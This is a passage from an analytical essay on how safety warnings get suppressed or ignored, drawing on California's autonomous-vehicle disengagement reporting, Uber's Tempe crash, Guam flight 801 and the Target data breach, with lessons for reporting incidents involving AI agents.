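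Ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement rewards those whose drivers are slower to take over. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with equally good software. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 50 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, and they take over 10 times but have one crash that an earlier takeover would have prevented. The first company averages 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second averages 10,000, so the second ranks higher even though it is more dangerous.

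Companies may also have differed in which takeovers they reported. The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required a takeover. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the same rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the department's description can differ from its own rule, companies could easily have interpreted the rule differently from one another.

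California has now dropped disengagement reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The DMV said in a statement that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists two further measures, hard braking and vehicle immobilisations.

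The new rule makes one important improvement, which is that a driver who takes over as a precaution no longer makes the company look worse. But it gives companies more room to decide what counts as a failure. Uber's car reported no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. If an attentive operator had braked for the woman, the old rule would clearly have covered the takeover, since safe operation required it. Under the new rule, coverage would depend on whether repeatedly misclassifying a pedestrian counts as a malfunction. It should, but a company might argue that it doesn't.

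The number of hard-braking events could also become a harmful target, because a company could reduce it by delaying emergency braking, as Uber did. Regulators need to consider that number alongside the number and severity of crashes.

After each takeover in one of Uber's test cars, a tablet showed the operator two buttons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. Developers of AI agents could ask users who stop an agent to make the same distinction, so that a rise in useful interventions would not look like a decline in performance.

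### Warnings that nobody acted on

The theft of customer data from the US retailer Target in late 2013 involved a different failure. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), thieves stole financial and personal information on as many as 110 million customers and moved it to a server in Eastern Europe. Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014) quotes the committee's staff as finding that Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings" from its security software. Some warned that attackers were installing malicious software, and others showed the route they planned to use to take the data out. Chiacu reported for Reuters that there was no indication that Target had responded to the warnings about malicious software.

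The staff report analysed already public information and divided the attack into the stages an intruder has to complete. Defenders can stop an attack at any stage, so the report counts each unanswered warning as a missed opportunity. This method shows where Target could have stopped the thieves, but not why its staff didn't respond. They may have been careless, or they may have seen hundreds of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. In the second case, the breach would be an argument for reducing false alerts.

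The three disasters together involved six safeguards, and only two of them had been cut back because of false alarms.

| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Guam's audible low-altitude alarm | The FAA had blocked it to reduce nuisance warnings |
| Guam's silent warning on a second display | It appeared six seconds before the crash, and the controller did not notice |
| Automatic callouts in flight 801's cockpit | They sounded, and the captain responded too late |
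| Uber's emergency braking | Uber had delayed and limited it because of false alarms |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | They were off because they conflicted with Uber's equipment |
| Target's security alerts | They reached the company, which apparently did not act on them |

The cockpit callouts on flight 801 show how easily people can ignore a warning that resembles a routine message. As the plane descended, an automatic voice announced its height above the ground, including "five hundred" 26 seconds before impact and "minimums" 12 seconds before. Pilots also hear these callouts on normal landings. When the voice added "sink rate" because the plane was descending too fast, the first officer replied "sink rate okay". A controller's message that the plane was too low would have been much harder to mistake for routine.

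The remedies also differ. A company that suppressed a useful warning can restore it, preferably in a more accurate form. If people received a warning and did nothing, sending more warnings may make matters worse, and the company should look at how many false warnings they receive, how clearly the serious ones stand out and whose job it is to respond. Totals of alarm-related deaths in hospitals also don't separate suppressed warnings from ignored ones.

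An incident report on an AI agent should therefore record whether the monitor flagged the action, whether anyone saw the flag, and whether someone had recently changed a rule or threshold that would have stopped it. Without this information, a company might respond to an ignored prompt by adding more prompts.

### What accident reports cannot count

Accident reports are good evidence of how cutting back a warning can lead to harm, but they don't reliably show how often it does. Investigators went to Guam because a plane had crashed there. They had no reason to visit airports where a similar cutback had done no harm, or where it had helped controllers notice a real emergency.

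Suppose 40 airports block most of their low-altitude alarms and 160 leave them on. Over ten years, one plane hits a hill near an airport in the first group. Four others crash the same way near airports in the second group, where controllers had overlooked real alarms among the false ones. Investigators would rightly say that the blocked alarm could have saved the first plane, and rightly blame false alarms for the other four crashes. Yet both groups had one crash for every 40 airports, so these crashes give no reason to prefer either policy.

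The harm that a quieter warning prevents is especially hard to see. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking could plausibly cause more collisions of this kind, so the delay may have prevented some, but nobody can point to a particular crash that it prevented.

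The FAA's checks after the Guam crash gave a partial view of other airports. The agency tested 192 low-altitude warning functions and found that all but two worked properly. Another, at Aspen, Colorado, was out of service because the mountains caused so many false alerts, and the FAA said it had told pilots. A fair comparison would have to include airports like Aspen and count both their accidents and the needless alarms they avoided.

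A further FAA review in September 1997 found two facilities where the warning heights were hundreds of feet too low because staff had entered them on the wrong scale. In January 1998, a small jet crashed about two miles short of a runway in Houston, where the warning height was 100 feet instead of the correct 402. These were mistakes rather than decisions to reduce nuisance alarms, but they had a similar effect. Such errors can easily go unnoticed because a warning height that is too low causes fewer alarms for controllers to complain about.

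Knowing the outcome also makes earlier decisions look worse. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) quotes Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, telling senators that the company was questioning its earlier judgements "with the benefit of hindsight and new information". That is a fair point about a single alert among many, but a weaker defence of the decisions at Guam and Tempe, because the danger was known beforehand. The FAA knew about the Kansas City case, and Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks.

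Before it restricted the alarm, the FAA could also have weighed nuisance alarms against missed warnings. It could have run recorded approaches and some simulated dangerous descents through the original, adjusted and blocked versions, then counted both errors for each version. It did a similar simulation after the crash, running flight 801's approach with the original settings.
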